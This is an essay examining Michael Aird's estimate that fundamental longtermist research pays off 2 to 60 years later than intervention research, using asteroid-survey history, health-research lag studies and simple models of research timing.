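# Why fundamental research may take decades longer than intervention research to pay off, and how confident one can be in that gap

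## The two kinds of research and the claim about their speed

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad define longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill uses much the same definition in his post *‘Longtermism’* and keeps the name "strong longtermism" for the claim that improving the long-run future is *the* key priority.

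People who hold even the milder view have limited money to spend on it, and some of that money goes to research. They can fund research on a particular action already being considered, or research that improves understanding of the world in ways that might bear on many actions. One worry about the more general research is that it may take longer to affect anything, possibly decades longer.

The terms for the two kinds of research come from Michael Aird (2020), in *Should marginal longtermist donations support fundamental or intervention research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. Intervention research, in his definition, aims to understand, design or rank a small set of specific actions that someone has already identified. Fundamental research aims to understand aspects of the world that may be relevant to a large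 set of possible actions, including actions nobody has thought of yet. (In places he writes "implementation research" where he means intervention research.) His examples pair up roughly like this:

| Field | Intervention research | Fundamental research |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | A specific deworming or antimalarial programme | Why disease is more common and harder to tackle in developing countries |
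| Animal welfare | A specific cultivated meat or vegan advocacy project | What drives public support for animal welfare measures, and what holds it back |
| Artificial intelligence | A specific technique for AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) | When and how transformative AI may arrive |
| Global catastrophes | A specific "alternative food" for a world where something has blocked out the sun or disabled industry | How likely various large-scale catastrophes are |

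In the last row, working out the cost of producing a certain food without sunlight teaches a researcher about that food and not much else. An estimate of how likely we are to face a catastrophe that makes such food necessary is relevant to decisions about the food, but also about shelters, arms control, and whether to spend money on catastrophes at all. The estimate is relevant to far more decisions but is enough to decide fewer of them, since a government that knows the probability still doesn't know which food to plan for.

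Whether a study is intervention research or fundamental research depends on the researcher's aim, not the method. Aird illustrates this with a study of one AI alignment technique. The study is intervention research if the researcher wants to understand or apply that technique, or to decide how much money it deserves. But it is fundamental research if the researcher uses the technique as a case study to learn how alignment techniques work in general, what tends to get in their way, or what people are still confused about. Historians do something similar when they reconstruct a specific event in detail to get a feel for a whole society. So fundamental research can be very concrete, and it can even include cost-effectiveness models of particular interventions.

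Distinguishing the two kinds of research by aim makes their speed hard to compare. The two versions of the alignment study could consist of the same experiments, which would take equally long to carry out, so any difference in when they pay off would have to arise afterwards. A reader may also be unable to tell from the finished paper which version it was. Someone compiling data on research lags will probably have to sort papers by something easier to observe than aim, and will then be measuring a related but different distinction.

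### Neighbouring distinctions

The best-known similar distinction is between basic and applied research. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's guide to collecting R&D statistics, defines basic research as work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, "without any particular application or use in view". Aird calls his own distinction only "somewhat similar". The difference is that fundamental research in his sense does have a use in view. The people who do it want to improve the long-run future, or reduce disease, but don't yet know which action would do that best. Research statisticians have a closer subcategory, "oriented basic research", which people do expecting it to supply a broad base of knowledge for solving problems later.

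The word "fundamental" can therefore mislead. C Tilli, who had a grant to explore ways of improving the scientific research system, doubted in a forum discussion that anyone could predict the consequences of fundamental discoveries very well. After reading Aird's post, C Tilli realised that they meant different things by the term. Aird's examples of fundamental research included research on public support for animal welfare, which C Tilli found "quite applied". C Tilli had been thinking of elementary particles and black holes, and thought this difference might explain their disagreement about prediction.

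I would be easy to make the same mistake about lags.

Someone will expect research to take many decades to produce anything useful if they think of particle physics, but might expect a couple of years if they think of a survey about farm animals. Evidence on how long physics or biology takes to reach applications only partly applies to Aird's claim.

Basic and applied research can overlap. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes challenged the dichotomy between them, which Vannevar Bush's report *Science, the Endless Frontier* had made influential in American science policy after the Second World War. Stokes's main example was Louis Pasteur, who laid the foundations of microbiology while working with practical uses in mind. According to *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes treated the quest for understanding and the consideration of use as separate inspirations for research,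 and he wanted to refute the view that research flows only one way, from basic to applied. Much of what longtermists call fundamental research seems to have both inspirations.

A closer parallel comes from the effective altruism community itself. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in a 2019 post for a research organisation that studies existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), arrange research in levels. Values research is about what to value, and is roughly ethics. Strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk, including, for example, how to divide resources among the various risks. Tactics research is about how to execute part of a strategic plan; their example is how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. Implementation follows, but is not a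 level of research. They place two other kinds of research alongside the levels: "informing research", about what the world is like, and "improvement research", which makes other research better.

Aird compares his fundamental and intervention research to Convergence Analysis's strategy and tactics research, but the categories match only loosely. The likelihood of a catastrophe, one of his examples of fundamental research, is a topic for informing research in Convergence's scheme, although the organisation prefers a broad definition of strategy research that includes the informing research it relies on. It also describes the boundary between strategy and tactics as gradual. In a later post that Aird helped to write, it went further, saying that there is no clear line between strategies and interventions because every intervention consists of even more concrete steps. For example, recruiting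 AI safety researchers is one of many interventions in a strategy, but it is also a problem with its own options, such as emailing people or meeting them.

The two schemes differ in a way that matters a lot for speed. Rozendal and colleagues define a level by its directness, meaning how closely the research informs action. If "fundamental" simply meant "far from action", it would be close to true by definition that fundamental research pays off later. Aird defines fundamental research by its breadth, the number of possible actions to which it is relevant, so whether it pays off later is an empirical question. Less direct questions do tend to have more widely relevant answers, as Rozendal and colleagues note, and to give less specific recommendations. But broad research can also be close to action. An estimate of the relative risks of pandemics and asteroids is broad, yet it is one short step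 from a decision if a funder must split a budget between the two this year.

### The estimate

Aird published his post on 30 November 2020. As a "quick guess", he gave 90% to the claim that the average wait for a pay-off is 2 to 60 years longer with fundamental research than with intervention research. The clock starts when the research begins and stops when it has what he calls an "actual impact on the world". The guess concerns the difference between two averages, so it is compatible with many fundamental projects paying off sooner than many intervention projects. (How much one can conclude from so wide an interval is a separate question.)

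He gave two reasons. The first is that fundamental research may take longer to conduct. He was about 70% confident that it does, and about 70% confident that the difference is less than 10 years. The second is that its findings may be less directly actionable, so people often need further fundamental and intervention research before they can base a decision on them. He was about 80% confident of this, and wouldn't have been surprised if it created a gap of several decades.

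The upper part of the range therefore depends mostly on the need for further research, because a difference of under 10 years in conducting the work can explain only a small part of a 40-year gap. Considering these two reasons alone, someone who accepts that difference and also thinks that general findings usually turn into usable advice within a few years should put the gap in the lower part of Aird's range.

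Aird offered these figures tentatively. He spent around 5 hours writing the post as a work test for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and around 3 more editing and adapting it, though he had already thought a fair amount about related matters. He wrote that it was very hard to be sure about the claims, or even about precisely what he meant by them. Both kinds of research are varied and they overlap, it is unclear which impacts one should want, and there is little data, at least on research that effective altruists fund and on impacts that matter to longtermists.

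He also guessed that most longtermists would broadly agree with him, and cited Rozendal and colleagues as an example. Their post supports his claim that fundamental research takes longer much better than it supports his estimate of how much longer. They write that strategy research needs enough time to produce results, because people must first create and refine models and uncover considerations that could overturn their priorities, and that some of it takes a long time. They don't say how many years any of this takes, though they do mention decades for building influence and coalitions.

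Despite the expected delay, Aird himself was moderately confident that the next million dollars of longtermist research funding should go to fundamental research, unless funders had unusually good opportunities in intervention research and none in fundamental research. He thought that longtermists' understanding of the basic questions was probably inadequate, that research could improve it, and that extra money would still help. Some chances to shape the future may close within decades, which favors faster research, but he thought the case for fundamental research was stronger.

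### Three parts of the gap

To test the estimate it helps to break the wait into pieces. For a single piece of research, the lag is the time from its start to its pay-off:

lag = time to conduct + follow-up research + uptake time

Time to conduct ends when the researchers have their finding. Follow-up research is whatever further work must happen before the finding tells anyone what to do. Uptake is the step in which decision-makers learn of usable advice and act on it. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between the two kinds of research splits in the same way:

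gap = difference in time to conduct + follow-up research + difference in uptake time

The middle term is the follow-up that fundamental research needs minus any that an intervention study needs, such as a larger trial. The sum works for means but generally not for medians. It also requires counting each year only once, even when officials start to act before follow-up ends. The averages cover only projects that eventually pay off, because a project that never does has no lag.

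As a hypothetical example, suppose a study of one alternative food takes 3 years, follow-up testing at scale takes 1 year, and a government then takes 6 years to add the food to its emergency plans. The total lag is 10 years. Now suppose estimating the likelihood of sun-blocking catastrophes takes 5 years, follow-up research on possible responses takes 12, and uptake again takes 6. This lag is 23 years, which is 13 years longer: 2 of the extra years come from the initial research, 11 from follow-up and none from uptake.

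The food study might well take up part of those 12 years. Aird is referring to this kind of work when he writes that fundamental findings may need later intervention research to supplement them. But if somebody had already finished the food study when the estimate came out, most of the follow-up would disappear, and so would the gap. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the fundamental research and how much usable intervention research already exists in the field.

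The time to conduct the research and the follow-up research it needs correspond to Aird's two reasons, but his account does not include the difference in uptake time. He considers that decision-makers may ignore or misunderstand fundamental research, but he treats this as a reason it might have little influence, not as a source of delay. He thinks a similar argument applies to intervention research, with perhaps somewhat less force. He also expects better fundamental understanding to inform some decisions fairly directly, such as the career advice of the organisation 80,000 Hours or the grants of the funder Open Philanthropy. A few funders who follow the research closely might act on a general finding faster than a health ministry acts on a specific one, so the difference in uptake time could be negative, and leaving it out would mean assuming it is zero.

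## What counts as an actual impact

Aird counts the lag as ending when research has an "actual impact on the world". Research that matters usually has several effects, often years apart, so counting to the earliest gives a much shorter lag than counting to the last. The starting point is just as open to interpretation.

The clock could start when a researcher has the idea, when a funder pays for the work, or when a journal publishes the result. It could stop at any of these:

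- a citation, when other researchers use the result
- a changed belief, when people who could act on the result come to accept it
- a changed decision, such as a grant that would otherwise have gone to someone else
- a changed policy, when a government or agency commits itself to a different course
- a changed outcome, such as fewer deaths or a lower chance of catastrophe

A single project therefore has fifteen possible lags. The endpoints don't always come in this order. Doctors sometimes take up a treatment before any guideline recommends it, and a study that measures the lag up to the guideline will then overstate the delay.

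### The 17-year figure

A literature review on time lags in health research found 23 papers with measurements. Three studies arrived at 17 years, which people in health policy often cite as the average time for research to reach clinical practice, but the studies measured different things.

Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to implementation. Grant and colleagues traced research on newborn care back through four generations of papers, so they measured the time between publications. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years was the top of that range, with 12 more typical. So the agreement on 17 years doesn't confirm much. The reviewers suspected that it might arise because citation indexes and people's memories reach back only so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can find.

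Another weakness of Balas and Boren's figure is that it adds up estimates from separate studies of successive stages, and one of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage. Allowing for that range, the reviewers put the total at 17 to 23 years.

Their study was also the only one to end at implementation. Many of the others stopped at a publication or a clinical guideline, so they don't show whether doctors changed what they did. The reviewers had the most trouble finding data on basic research and on the step from a basic finding to something doctors can test on patients. Basic research is medicine's closest equivalent to fundamental research, so the comparison has the least evidence on the side where people expect long lags.

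Changing the assumed lag by a few years can considerably affect the estimated return on research. Economists who assumed a lag of 17 years estimated that British research into heart disease returned 9% a year in health improvements alone. With a lag of 10 years the figure was 13%, and with 25 years it was 6%.

### One line of research, many lags

Research on asteroid impacts is a good case because most of the dates are on record. On 6 June 1980, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) published their hypothesis that an asteroid had struck the Earth, causing the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Part of their evidence was iridium, a metal more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust, in clay from the time of the extinction. They wanted to explain an event from 65 million years ago and had no policy in mind. But other scientists soon began to think about the next impact.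 In a later report on the hazard, NASA traced significant scientific interest in it back to this paper.

| What one counts as the pay-off | Event | Date | Years since the 1980 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers use the idea | NASA holds a workshop on impacts | 13 July 1981 | 1.1 |
| Changed belief | Mainstream scientists come to accept the hazard | During the 1980s | Under 10 |
| Changed decision | The US House of Representatives tells NASA to study a search | 26 September 1990 | 10.3 |
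| Usable advice | The Spaceguard report proposes a survey | 25 January 1992 | 11.6 |
| Changed policy | NASA commits itself to a survey goal | 21 May 1998 | 18.0 |
| Policy carried out | NASA announces that it has met the goal | 29 September 2011 | 31.3 |
| Means of prevention tested | The DART spacecraft hits an asteroid | 26 September 2022 | 42.3 |
| Changed outcome | Somebody prevents an impact | Not so far | None |

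*The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) proposed an international network of telescopes. The NASA workshop behind the report thought the network could complete a nearly full census of large asteroids in about 25 years, instead of the several centuries it would have taken at the discovery rate of the time. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) larger than 1 km within ten years. An impact by an object that size could disrupt the global climate.

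So the lag for the same research ranges from 1 year to 42, depending only on which event counts as the impact. That 41-year difference is about two thirds of the width of Aird's interval.

Some of these dates are also uncertain. In 2000, astronomers who worked on the search disagreed about when its ten years had begun. Morrison (2000), in *NEO News*, traced the ten-year figure to a request that Congress made in 1994. In 1995, NASA effectively turned down a committee's plan for meeting that request, but it committed to the goal in 1998. Alan Harris, another astronomer, thought the ten years had begun in 1997 or 1998. He also calculated that, at the pace of the time, the survey would not reach 90% until 2015.

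The end of the survey was no easier to date, because nobody knew how many asteroids there were to find. In June 2008 Harris counted 742 large ones out of an estimated 940, or 79%. Morrison (2008) explained in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* that a NASA official with nearly the same count got 86% by using a lower estimate of the total. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced success three years later, in *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (2011), after an infrared telescope had improved the estimate of the total. By then astronomers had found 911 out of an estimated 981, or 93%, so they must have passed 90% some time before they knew it.

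The DART test has the same problem. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, and NASA (2022) confirmed that the collision had changed its motion. It shortened an orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes, when scientists had hoped for 10 minutes (DW, *NASA says it succeeded in altering asteroid's orbit*, 2022). But ESA described a second mission, Hera, as necessary to turn the experiment into a repeatable technique (*Hera team congratulates NASA asteroid impactors*, 2022). Hera's team presented its first findings on 25 November 2026, with six months of study still to go (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026). If only a dependable method of deflection counts as an impact, the lag from the 1980 paper is over 46 years and still growing.

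The lag also depends on the starting date. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* reports that its results were presented at geological meetings from early 1979. The work must have begun before that, so every figure in the table is at least a year too short if the lag is measured from the start of the research. The idea of the hazard is much older. NASA noted that Fletcher Watson estimated the rate of impacts in 1941 from the first three Earth-approaching asteroids discovered. Watson's estimate is closer than the dinosaur paper to what Aird means by fundamental research, since Aird's examples include the likelihood of various catastrophes. The House's instruction to NASA came about 49 years after Watson's estimate, and NASA's commitment came about 57 years after it.

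The Spaceguard report was intervention research, because it designed one particular programme. It came out 6.3 years before NASA's commitment, and the dinosaur paper came out 18.0 years before, a gap of 11.6 years when calculated from the unrounded lags. Measuring to the completed survey instead lengthens both lags equally, so the gap stays the same. When two pieces of research lead to the same event, the gap between their lags is just the time between their publication dates, whichever shared event one picks.

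The gap does change if the two kinds of research get credit for different events. If the dinosaur paper paid off when the House acted in 1990, before the Spaceguard report existed, its lag is 10.3 years and the gap shrinks to 4. If the payoff is instead DART, the deflection test, the gap is about 22 years, because Andrea Milani, a mathematician and astronomer, outlined the test in 2002, 20 years before DART. All three figures fall within Aird's range, and one could defend any of them.

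### Whether knowing is enough

The survey found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the foreseeable future. It is not obvious whether this was a pay-off, and the people closest to the survey disagreed about whether the survey had made anyone safer. Morrison (2004) collected their arguments in *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction*.

David Tholen, an astronomer, thought the survey had not reduced the risk. If no large asteroid is on its way, he argued, the risk is zero and always was, even though people didn't know it. Only moving an asteroid could change the risk. Rusty Schweickart, whose B612 Foundation works on asteroid deflection, largely agreed. Harris replied that the remaining risk is the chance that any one undiscovered asteroid will hit, multiplied by the number still undiscovered, so each discovery of a harmless asteroid lowers the risk. The journalist Oliver Morton agreed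 that people were safer, but thought this was beside the point because the survey existed to measure how safe they were.

Tholen is talking about what will happen, while Harris is talking about what people have reason to expect. Both are right, but their views imply different lags. If only outcomes count, the survey has produced no benefit so far, because the same asteroids would have missed the Earth without it. If a fall in expected harm counts, the benefit came gradually. Astronomers were about halfway to their target by June 2000, 20 years after the dinosaur paper. By 2008, on Harris's estimate, they had examined the objects responsible for more than 90% of the risk.

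It seems more useful to ask whether the knowledge changed what anyone did. If the survey had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would probably have had decades to deflect it, and the discovery would clearly have mattered. Good news can also change decisions. In the article that Morrison reprinted in 2008, Harris estimated the remaining risk at around 80 deaths a year on average, compared with about 300 assumed in an earlier study, and suggested rethinking the plan to search for asteroids down to 140 metres. If an agency had taken this advice and spent the money on something else, the survey would have had a real effect even with no asteroid to deflect. But in 2013 NASA was still working towards a deadline from Congress for finding 90% of these smaller objects, and expected to miss it by ten years, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser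 brief Congress* (2013).

A changed decision is probably the best general-purpose endpoint for comparing the two kinds of research. It marks the end of uptake in the three-part sum, and people can usually observe it, whereas they often can't observe outcomes. It also excludes research that other researchers cite but nobody uses. However, it counts bad decisions as well as good ones.

### When the outcome lies centuries away

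The last row of the table matters most for longtermist research, but it may stay empty even if the research succeeds. If an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens once in a million years on average, which is within the range of astronomers' estimates, the chance of one in any particular century is about 1 in 10,000. A century without such an impact would be almost no evidence that planetary defence works, because the probability of that was 99.99% anyway. Research meant to improve the world in a thousand years' time is even harder to assess, because its funders won't live to see the results.

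People may also not know whether an effect is good. Tholen pointed out that moving an asteroid could also increase the risk, if someone moved it onto a collision course. The DART test counts as an impact if any effect on the world does. Counting only beneficial effects means waiting until people know whether the effect is good, which may take far longer than producing the effect. This might be a bigger problem for fundamental research, because findings that bear on many actions give people more ways to use them, both good and bad.

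The lag between a paper and an outcome doesn't measure how much the paper contributed to that outcome. The House acted in 1990 after the dinosaur paper, but also after an asteroid had passed close to the Earth and a professional society of aerospace engineers had lobbied for a search. NASA's commitment followed the comet that hit Jupiter, a false alarm about another asteroid, and several television documentaries. If the House would have acted in 1993 without the dinosaur paper, the paper brought the search forward by only three years, though its lag would still be 10.3 years.

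Sharing the credit also changes the average lag. If Watson's estimate and the dinosaur paper each deserve half the credit for 1990, the average is about 30 years, halfway between 49 and 10. Giving all the credit to the later paper makes it 10. Studies that trace a success to one recent publication will therefore tend to find short lags. This probably affects fundamental research more, because its contributions are often older and easier to overlook.

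Some research has an impact by preventing a mistake. Aird's case for fundamental research relies partly on this, since better understanding could stop longtermists from studying the wrong interventions, or even harmful ones. A funder might plan to spend \$10 million on a project in 2030, then drop the plan in 2027 after reading a report that undermines the reasons for it. The decision would change in 2027, but the money would not have been spent until 2030, and the harm might have come later still. Unless the funder wrote the plan down, an outsider looking for the report's effects will find none and may record it as having had no impact.

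### Research that never pays off

Much research never pays off, which makes an average lag hard to define. The three-part sum leaves such projects out. If one includes them and treats their lags as infinite, a single failure makes the average infinite. Both fundamental and intervention research surely include failures, so the gap between their averages becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

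In an Australian study of how long clinical research took to get from ethical approval to publication, the range for projects with negative or inconclusive results extended to infinity. Publication is an easy endpoint to reach, and the later the endpoint one chooses, the more projects never reach it.

There are at least three ways to correct the average. We can compare them using ten hypothetical projects of each kind. Seven of the intervention projects pay off, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 14 years, and the other three never do. Four of the fundamental projects pay off, after 8, 14, 20 and 30 years, and the other six never do.

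| Measure | Intervention | Fundamental | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over successes only | 6 years | 18 years | 12 years |
| Median over all ten projects | 7 years | Never | No finite value |
| Share paid off by year 10 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Share paid off by year 20 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Share paid off by year 40 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

Averaging over successes gives a single number of years and keeps the three-part sum intact. But it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose one of the failed fundamental projects turns out to pay off after all, in year 78. Fundamental research has done better than before, yet its average lag rises from 18 years to 30, and the gap doubles from 12 to 24. A funder could also "improve" the average by abandoning every slow project. (When some successes are still to come, there is also truncation, because the average then leaves out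 the slowest ones.)

A median over all projects avoids this because it counts a failure as taking longer than any success. The median is finite as long as more than half of the projects pay off. In fundamental research, where a few findings may produce most of the benefit, that could easily be false, and the median would then show only that most projects fail.

The share paid off by year *t* works whatever the failure rate:

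share(*t*) = projects with a lag of *t* years or less ÷ all projects

This measure accounts for both speed and success while keeping them distinct. It can also be converted into years by calculating how much longer fundamental research takes to reach the same share. In the example, intervention research reaches 10% in year 2 and fundamental research in year 8, a gap of 6 years. The gap is 16 years at 30% and 25 years at 40%. Above 40%, fundamental research never reaches the same share. So even with complete data and an agreed end point, the gap can have several correct values, depending on the share chosen.

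Aird's 2 to 60 years makes most sense as a difference in average time to impact between successful projects of each kind. On that reading, it leaves out how often each kind of research succeeds, and in the example a funder should probably care at least as much about the difference between 70% and 40% success rates as about the 12 years. Success rates also don't measure the size of an impact, so a finding that redirects a whole field counts the same as one that moves a single small grant.

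## Whether fundamental research takes longer to conduct

Fundamental research may take longer to pay off partly because it takes longer to conduct. Aird thought that it probably does take longer, probably by less than ten years, but he didn't say why. There are several plausible causes, though some of them also slow down intervention research.

### Unclear questions and weak feedback

A researcher studying one food for use after a catastrophe can begin by measuring its yield and cost, but a researcher estimating how likely such catastrophes are must first decide what counts as one, over what period, and whether a war and the famine that follows it are one catastrophe or two. Rozendal and colleagues call this work disentanglement. They expect it to slow the early stages of any field, and they don't think progress on more abstract questions can replace it. Resolving a dispute in ethics, for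 example, won't untangle questions about strategy.

The food researcher also learns about mistakes sooner. A crop failure is obvious within a season, but an estimate that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this century could be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. In the discussion below their post, Rozendal and colleagues point out that companies can use profit to adjust their strategies, while organisations working on existential risk have no such measure. Aird also thought that intervention research might offer better feedback, though he noted that some fundamental research is quite concrete.

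Weak feedback may not make projects longer, though. Researchers who can't tell whether they are right may keep revising for years, but they may also stop early, because no failed test forces them to continue. A clinical trial has to run until enough patients have recovered or died, whereas researchers can finish an essay on the likelihood of catastrophes when their grant ends. Weak feedback might therefore lower the quality of fundamental research more than it lengthens the work.

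### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues also propose a model of how research develops. They apply it separately to research on values, strategy and tactics, and suggest that the cumulative value of each follows an S-shaped curve as the field matures.

The value grows slowly at first. Researchers lack answers to the more abstract questions on which their own depend, so they often work on things that turn out not to matter, and their problems are still vague and entangled. Growth then speeds up, because researchers can recognise irrelevant questions in advance and each successful piece of work tends to raise several new questions worth answering. It slows again once researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, require information that nobody has yet, or belong to a more concrete level of research. Extra money then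 does more good at that more concrete level.

Rozendal and colleagues propose this curve without data. They don't fit it to the history of any field or estimate how many years each phase lasts. They use it to argue for funding strategy research now, because they think people working on existential risk know roughly what they want but not how to get it.

Even if the model is right, it doesn't imply that fundamental research is slower in general. Tactics research follows the same kind of curve, so early work on a new type of intervention should be slow too. The model also describes the output of a whole field, not how long each project takes. Every project in a young field could take only six months, and the curve would still start slowly if most of them produced little. The model implies a longer time to conduct only if the whole slow phase counts as a single piece of research.

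It is also hard to know where a field is on the curve, because progress is slow at both ends. Max, a commenter on the post, thought that this type of research had already found almost all the "crucial considerations" it could reliably find, meaning those that would radically change people's priorities. He suspected that many more existed but doubted that anyone could find them. David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the post, was more optimistic, and Max replied that valuable results in the next few years could prove his own view wrong. If Max was right, the field was nearer the top of its curve than the bottom, and patience wouldn't help much. He admitted that he had no very crisp arguments or data for his view either.

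### The burden of knowledge

Fundamental researchers might also need longer training. The economist Benjamin Jones has studied what he calls the "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. New researchers can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) looked for both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. It used age at first patent as a proxy for length of training, with birth dates for about 56,000 inventors found through a public website. It measured specialisation by how rarely inventors who worked alone switched technological fields between consecutive patents.

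| Measure | Change over time | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | About 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
| Specialisation | Up about 6% per decade | Greater where there is more prior knowledge |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 over the whole period | From 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs |

The differences between fields matter more here than the changes over time. Inventors of drugs get their first patent at about the same age as inventors of amusement devices, though they should start later if fields with more to learn required longer training. Jones counted only first patents between the ages of 25 and 35, which would hide some variation, but he reports similar results for other age ranges. He also estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and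 so on. Where this count was one standard deviation higher, inventors were at most 0.1 years older at their first patent.

Jones attributes this to career choice. Few people would enter a field that required extra years of study but paid no better, so people study for about as long in every field. In fields with more to know, they learn a narrower part of it.

His other evidence supports the same conclusion. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied Nobel Prize-winning research alongside great technological inventions listed in almanacs. He estimated that the American innovators behind this work became active in research at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) describes the same trend among science laureates. About 20% of the earliest winners did their prize-winning work before they were 30,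 but by 2000 almost none did. Yet the Nobel winners and the inventors did their work at very similar ages. Prize-winning science isn't the same as fundamental research, but if understanding the world took many more years of training than inventing things, this comparison would probably show some sign of it.

How long research takes may depend more on its method than on its aim. City A.M.'s *You're probably too old to become a Nobel Prize winner* reports 2007 research which found that conceptual innovators did their best work at 25, while experimental innovators tended to peak in their mid-50s. Fundamental research in Aird's sense can be conceptual or experimental.

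Training also falls mostly outside the lag, because the lag is measured from the start of a piece of research and one trained person can carry out many projects. Jones found that the time between an inventor's successive patents was short and showed no trend, so inventors were starting later but not taking longer over each invention. If a funder had to train a field's researchers from scratch, that might add several years to the lag for their first projects, but nothing for later ones.

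### Waiting for outcomes

Intervention research often has to wait until the intervention has had time to work. Ioannidis (1998) studied 109 trials of HIV treatments that two research groups conducted between 1986 and 1996. The median time from the start of enrolment to publication was 5.5 years. (The review of medical time lags discussed earlier lists this figure as starting at registration.) Trials that favoured the new treatment took 4.3 years and negative trials took 6.5.

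Much of that time was spent on writing and publishing. The median trial took 2.3 years to finish following its patients if its results were statistically significant and 2.5 years if they weren't. Publication took another 1.7 years for trials with significant results and 3.0 years for the rest. Excluding publication and the planning before enrolment, conducting a trial probably took closer to three years than five and a half.

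The extra delay for negative results may not be general. In *No difference found in time to publication by statistical significance*, Jefferson, Fairhurst and Cooper (2016) found no such delay among trials published in four leading medical journals, though this sample leaves out trials that never reached those journals. In any case, fundamental researchers also have to write up and publish their work, so this part of the 5.5 years is weak evidence about the gap.

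The length of a trial depends heavily on how soon its outcomes appear. In 1986, researchers stopped the first randomised trial of the HIV drug AZT after an average of four months, because it had substantially reduced deaths. But as treatment improved, deaths became too rare for trials to produce results so quickly. AIDS-related mortality in trials fell from over 5% in 1995 to under 1% in 1999, according to Treatment Action Group's *Eradication’s Ebb Finds Researchers Wrestling Again with Clinical Outcome Concerns*. Michael Hughes, who directed a statistics centre for paediatric AIDS trials, said that trials measuring deaths might therefore have to last five or six years, or even ten.

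A trial that enrols 1,000 people and needs about 100 deaths to give a clear answer takes about 2 years if 5% of participants die each year, and about 10 years if 1% do.

Researchers can't wait for the outcome of many longtermist interventions. To study a catastrophe shelter, for example, they test whether the ventilation works or how long the food lasts. This might take months, and it leaves some doubt about whether the shelter would save anyone. So the AIDS trials are a good guide to how long it takes to study interventions like vaccines, which researchers can test on the outcome they care about, but a poor guide for much of what longtermists study.

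### Short contributions

Fundamental research can also be very quick. Aird notes that it includes low-effort work such as a blog post in which someone makes their intuitive model of a phenomenon explicit. Such a post might take an afternoon, and if it helps readers spot an assumption they all shared, it has improved their understanding faster than almost any trial could.

Counting only the afternoon leaves out the months or years of thinking that made the post possible. But an expert's quick estimate of what an intervention costs also depends on earlier thinking, so the omission doesn't clearly favour either kind of research.

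Short contributions make the average duration hard to interpret. Nine essays that take a week each and one research programme that takes ten years average about one year. If nearly all the value comes from the programme, someone deciding what to fund should care much more about the ten years than about the average.

### Doing the most informative part first

In a comment on his own post, Aird found some support for fundamental research in Jacob Steinhardt's advice on how to order the parts of a project. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, considers projects in which every part must succeed, with examples mainly from machine learning and mathematics. He advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible by starting with parts that are likely to fail and quick to check. If researchers start with the easiest part, an obstacle in the hard part may make their earlier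 work worthless. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a part can be long and laborious yet almost certain to succeed.

Suppose a researcher will recommend a food only if two things are true. Sun-blocking catastrophes must be likely enough to justify preparing for them, which takes 100 hours to find out and has a 40% chance of ending the project. The food must also be cheap enough, which takes 300 hours to find out and has a 30% chance of ending it. The expected hours are:

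fundamental question first: 100 + 0.6 × 300 = 280

intervention question first: 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 370

Starting with the fundamental question saves 90 hours on average. More generally, if the two failures are independent and come to light only at the end of each part, the researcher should start with whichever part has the higher value of

chance of failure ÷ hours

This rate is 0.4% per hour for the fundamental question and 0.1% for the intervention question. If a failure can be discovered at any moment, Steinhardt uses a slightly different rate, −ln(chance of success) ÷ hours. The two rules can disagree in close cases, such as his example of a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a 4-hour task with a 40% chance. The first rule puts the short task first, but the second reverses the order.

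Aird expected fundamental research to reduce longtermists' uncertainty faster than intervention research would, so that somewhat prioritising it would waste fewer hours on work of little value. He called this an empirical and contestable claim, and noted that Steinhardt's post wasn't specifically about the two kinds of research. Changing the example shows how much depends on the numbers:

| Version of the example | Expected hours, fundamental first | Expected hours, intervention first |
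|---|---|---|
| Original | 280 | 370 |
| The fundamental question takes 600 hours | 780 | 720 |
| The fundamental question has only a 5% chance of ending the project | 385 | 370 |
| The fundamental question takes 600 hours but bears on five foods, each needing its own 300-hour study | 1,500 | 2,099 |

The 600-hour version is a problem for Aird, because if fundamental research takes longer to conduct, as he suspected, that is a reason to do it later. The 5% version is also a problem, because research on many fundamental questions may be too inconclusive to save any work. But the version with five foods supports him, because one negative answer makes all five studies unnecessary. It is probably also the most realistic version, since fundamental research is by definition relevant to many possible actions.

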